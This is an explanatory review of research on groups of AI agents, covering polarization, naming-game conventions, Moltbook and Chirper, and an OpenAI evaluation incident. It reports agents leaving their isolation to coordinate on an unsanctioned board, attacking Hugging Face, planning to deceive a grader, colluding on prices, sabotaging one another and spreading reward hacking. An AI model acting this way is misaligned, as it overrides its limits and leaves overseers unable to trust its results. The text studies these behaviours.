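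There are six possible pairs, so a random choice would pick the two like-minded people 17% of the time. Human participants picked them 20% to 40% of the time on a university campus and 58% to 62% in a workplace version. Averaged over all versions, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked them 93% of the time, Qwen 2.5 67% and Llama 3 66%. The agents clearly preferred like-minded people, although the rates for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 are only slightly above those for people in the workplace version.

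The researchers then replaced race with arbitrary labels, "A" and "B", and agents still chose by opinion. This shows that a shared opinion outweighs a meaningless label, but not whether the label alone would create loyalty. Two 2026 papers by Messi Lee, cited in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), report that agents have this "minimal-group" bias and trust members of their own group more.

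Borah and colleagues also tested whether agents would favour a political ally over a more accurate source. Fifty agents with political preferences had to guess whether sentences followed a hidden pattern. After each guess, an agent picked one of two sources, saw that source's answer and could change its own. One source usually agreed with the agent about politics but was right only half the time. Another usually disagreed but was right 80% of the time. Agents chose the political ally at least 70% of the time, even though politics had nothing to do with the task. This is good evidence of favouritism, but the researchers had put the agents' politics in the prompt and shown the agents the sources' political views beforehand.

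Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues (2026), in *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization*, asked agents how warmly they felt towards each party. They paired 154 agents running on Gemini Flash 2.0, one Democrat with one Republican, and had each pair discuss either the meaning of life or immigration. Afterwards, Democrats rated Republicans about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and Republicans rated Democrats about 1 point higher. The gains were nearly the same for both topics, so talking to the other side did not make these agents more hostile, even when they discussed politics.

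Agents without a party were easier to sway. In each of 50 runs, the researchers placed one non-partisan agent among ten Republicans discussing a climate post by Joe Biden. At the end, 64% of the non-partisans gave answers that placed them with the Republicans and 4% with the Democrats. When the researchers added three Democrats to the discussion, the shares were 46% and 2%. If that version also had 50 runs, nine fewer agents sided with the Republicans, which is slightly too few to rule out chance.

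So discussion with other agents can lead an agent to take a side, at least briefly. But the agent still had the whole discussion in its memory when it answered the questionnaire, and nobody asked it again later. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), an earlier experiment, similarly found that agents moved towards extreme positions when they discussed a subject only with others who agreed.

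### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave their agents no personas or opinions. The agents played the naming game, in which two agents drawn at random from a population each pick a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. An agent remembers only its last five meetings and doesn't know that it belongs to a population.

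Suppose four agents each choose between the letters Q and M. An agent usually keeps its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q | M | M | M | A and B fail, C and D match |
| 2 | M | Q | M | M | A and C match, B and D fail |
| 3 | M | M | M | Q | A and B match, C and D fail |
| 4 | M | M | M | M | Everyone matches |

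In round 4, D returns to M after failing with Q. C has also just failed, but it keeps M because it has already matched on M twice. All four agents now use M, although each saw only its own meetings.

In the real experiment, 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on the same one by about round 15 with three of the four models, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed.

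Some letters won more often than others, even when agents tested alone had no preference. With Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time. By the third meeting the figure was 56.3%, because agents reacted differently to the same history depending on which letter had won.

The researchers then added agents that always played the losing letter. If there were enough of them, everyone else switched to it. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population, or a single agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in use. Unlike the keyword counts in Project Sid's study of religious conversion, this test measures what agents do, and an agent can switch back.

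Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the game may have been in the models' training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. The agents could therefore have been reproducing published research instead of developing a convention.

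Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the models assumed there was only one other player. If every agent had kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. A known strategy also wouldn't explain why a small minority could overturn an established convention. The reply is convincing about how the whole population came to agree. The models may still have learned from their training data how to respond to each success or failure, but that matters less if the question is what agents do rather than why.

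The game rewards agreement and gives agents no reason to form two groups. The closest thing it has to a faction is the committed minority, which stays together because the researchers fixed its behaviour.

### Simulators beside Chirper and Moltbook

About 91% of political follows on Chirper stayed within one camp, nearly the same as the 92% in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. The similarity is misleading because Chirper's camps were so unequal in size that random following would have kept about 74% of follows within a camp. The simulated parties were presumably closer in size, as they are among US voters, so random following would have kept nearer 50% within a party.

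Hashemi and Macy compared Chirper with the networks that Chang and colleagues had generated. Ties between camps were equally rare in both, relative to the camps' sizes. The generated networks had an assortativity of 0.21, somewhat higher than Chirper's but well below the figure for people. By that measure, the generated networks are less divided than human ones, which contradicts Chang and colleagues' other comparisons. Whether agents are more or less divided than people therefore depends on both the measure and the simulation.

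Moltbook had few of the conditions that produced camps in the simulators. Its agents did not have to belong to a party, they rarely posted political propaganda, and at first the platform discouraged them from following many accounts. Larooij and Törnberg's agents all had profiles they could use to judge one another, and the program regularly let them follow someone. The lack of visible camps on Moltbook is therefore compatible with the simulations. An operator who gave a thousand Moltbook agents opposing persona files might well produce camps there.

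The simulated camps also had little chance to break up. Larooij and Törnberg's agents could follow accounts but not unfollow them, and their personas stayed fixed, whereas Moltbook's agents often abandoned or drifted from theirs.

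## What the networks indicate about collective action by AI agents

Most comments on Moltbook never received a reply, and no study has found a faction there that passes all four tests. This is reassuring if the reason is that language models are bad at forming groups, because the same weakness should limit them elsewhere. But Moltbook's agents may have had nothing to gain from forming a group, in which case the site is poor evidence about agents that would benefit from one.

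Agents can also cause trouble together without forming a faction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to reach it together. In one of the report's tests, two copies of GPT-3.5 had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Ordinary copies failed in 2 of 40 simulations. American and Indian driving rules call for pulling over to opposite sides, and when the researchers trained one copy on each set of rules, the pair failed in 31 of 40.

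In a conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that some of them could improve on without making the others worse off. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an example in which three agents, unaware of each other, had to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. Agents on every model tested began to sabotage each other. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled.

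AI agents can also cooperate in ways that people don't want, such as by colluding. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing competing sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices without one by watching a public list. A search for factions would have missed these agents because they had no rival group.

### Two readings of Moltbook

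On the sceptical reading, the agents had no lasting ties or shared aims, and people staged much of what looked like a movement. The main evidence for this reading is Li, Li and Zhou's finding of "interaction without influence". Cobus Greyling and George Chalhoub stressed the staging.

This is largely right as a description of Moltbook, but weaker as a forecast. Human staging discredits much of the evidence that agents organised themselves, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have.

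Jack Clark and Scott Alexander were more wary, and treated the site as an early sign of what more capable agents might do. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that many groups of agents have depended on elaborate prompts, and that developers will increasingly train models for teamwork instead. If so, the behaviour of models without that training is a poor guide to how future agents will act together.

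Anthropic has some evidence that newer models work together differently. It gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a fantasy game. Agents on the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, changed the same files, but most of their changes clashed and never became part of the game. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes into the game. All the games were bad, so working together more smoothly was not yet enough to produce a good one.

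The cautionary reading also depends on incentives, since an agent on Moltbook had no project that it could finish only with help.

### The message board in OpenAI's evaluation

In July 2026, hundreds of agents acted together without any person asking them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but some found that they could leave messages in a shared service for installing software.

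METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the board.

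Most of the agents on the board were stuck. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. Time may explain part of this, because agents with hard tasks kept working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they worked.

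Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the answers, so they made it their common aim to deceive it. Hundreds of agents spent days on this, although OpenAI was not running any such check.

#### How roles developed

The board began when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 asked for ideas about its task, which it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. The first message was so terse that an outsider would have struggled to understand it. METR suggests that agents understood each other easily because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

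About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes. This successor became the main coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents it gave work to often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, 9 had received work that originated with the successor.

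Other agents looked for those with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the rest useful information. Agents also assigned owners to shared work and let each other veto plans.

These rules worked unevenly. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier step, received none, and went ahead. Some agents overwrote each other's work. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, several began to sign their messages cryptographically.

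On 11 July, after some agents had gained access to part of Hugging Face's systems, hundreds abandoned other projects to join the attack. New coordinators took over. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Early the next day, a large share of the runs stopped at once, for reasons METR could not establish. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then, and activity fell sharply.

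#### Why they joined, and what they wrote about each other

METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
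| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Nearly all of them, then, expected the attack to help with their own tasks. Loyalty to the group was a less common motive.

The agents still wrote about each other with some warmth. One wrote "We've found other agents!" when it found the board. They called each other "peers" and the group a "collective". METR noticed no agents that took the others' results without sharing their own efforts. One agent that hesitated to sacrifice its run reasoned, "We should obey collective."

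The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose. Many of the volunteers had already seen their answers and believed that the imagined grader would fail them whatever they did. An agent with a very large remaining budget eventually agreed to end its run because its prospects were "maybe already near zero". But the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its version minutes before submitting, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

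The presence of other agents also seems to have made the attack easier to justify. Many agents recognised that it was outside their task. One of them wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

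This was collusion as defined by Hammond and colleagues, who extend the word to agents whose interests fit together but are "jointly misaligned" with what people want. It was not a faction, because only individual agents dissented and no opposing camp formed.

#### How far the account can be trusted

Training may have prepared the agents for the July board, although no person set it up. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving notes for each other during training in May, when one asked whether any other agent had a file it needed. The internal research model behind most of the July activity was trained while such boards were in use. A researcher also told METR that developers had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. We don't know how much either kind of training contributed.

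The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the motives attributed to the agents. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. METR warns that its analysis agents may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. OpenAI also defined the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information, although METR states that the report notes any important removals.

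### Cheating that spreads between agents

The July incident can't establish what made agents join, because there was no identical evaluation without a message board to compare it with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested part of the question in 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating on the task.

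Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the problem. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

Agents working in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's code that cheated and was accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

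This comparison seems to come from teams whose records built up as they worked, which would exaggerate the effect. If a problem is easy to cheat on, the record will contain more cheats, but agents would also cheat more on that problem without seeing the record. In other experiments, Vaid controlled what the record contained, and one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% on GPT-4.1. These increases are good evidence that seeing the cheat made agents cheat more.

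The starting rate of 44% is high because the instructions encouraged cheating by stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that received this sentence while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Much of the effect therefore comes from seeing a working example with a sign of approval, whoever wrote it.

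Removing the approval reduced cheating but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

#### Networks of 256 agents

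Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and, like the committed minorities in the naming game, never changed its behaviour. Another 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

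The planted cheater can't have caused all of the cheating. Its six neighbours were about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, and 11% of those agents cheated, so most of the cheaters had not seen its code. They had probably seen honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, a record of six honest failures raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

No agent cheated on the second problem Vaid used in the networks. If the 44% and 2% figures cover both problems, some of the gap between them comes from the choice of problem rather than from the neighbours.

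Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When a team's record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A single warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The habit of cheating weakened without memory of the earlier conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then got a new problem with an empty record. When the conversation continued, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

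Each agent cheated on its own task, so none of this was joint action. The experiments show how a practice can spread through a group, but not how a group comes to divide work or choose a coordinator.

### Conditions for joint action

The four settings differ in several ways at once.

| Condition | Moltbook | Chirper | OpenAI's evaluation | Vaid's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common task | None | None | Separate tasks, shared obstacle | Same problem within a team |
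| Reward | Votes, sometimes token fees | Likes and follows | A passing score | Acceptance of the code |
| Lasting memory | Files holding part of what an agent has read | Past posts and summaries of encounters | Runs lasting up to several days, plus the board | Mostly the record of the previous round |
| A channel all read | No, each agent saw a few posts | No, each agent had its own feed | Yes, for agents that found the board | Yes in teams, neighbours only in networks |
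| Ability to act outside the site | Yes, through the operator's computer | Web searches | Yes, after bypassing controls | No |
| Same base model | Several, often Claude at first | Mostly GPT-3.5 at first, later several | About 95% one model | Usually |

The evidence isolates the effects of only a few of these differences. Vaid varied what agents saw in the shared record, whether it was labelled as accepted, and whether anyone posted a warning. Each of these changed the agents' behaviour. The sentence about acceptance shows that agents respond to a stated standard of success even when they work alone. The experiment with written notes shows that agents keep a habit better in a continuous conversation than when they work from a summary.

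A common task plausibly helps AI agents act collectively. The agents on OpenAI's board helped each other because they faced the same obstacle, and Moltbook's agents had nothing comparable. But no experiment has compared agents that share an obstacle with otherwise identical agents that don't. Anthropic came fairly close when it gave 45 agents a forum and the same instruction to find flaws in 15 software projects. These agents built tools and began to specialise. However, in the parts of the projects that were also searched by agents working separately, both groups found flaws at about the same cost, so the benefit of the forum is unclear.

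A shared base model may have made it easier for the agents in the July attack to coordinate, but this too is only plausible. Vaid's results show that it matters which model agents run on, but not whether a group running on several models would have behaved differently from a group running on one.

The ability to act outside the site can't explain the difference by itself, because many of Moltbook's agents had it too. That ability mainly affects how much harm a group can do once formed.

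Instructions and safeguards, which the table leaves out, also matter. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. The test did not measure whether agents would look for one another and cooperate.
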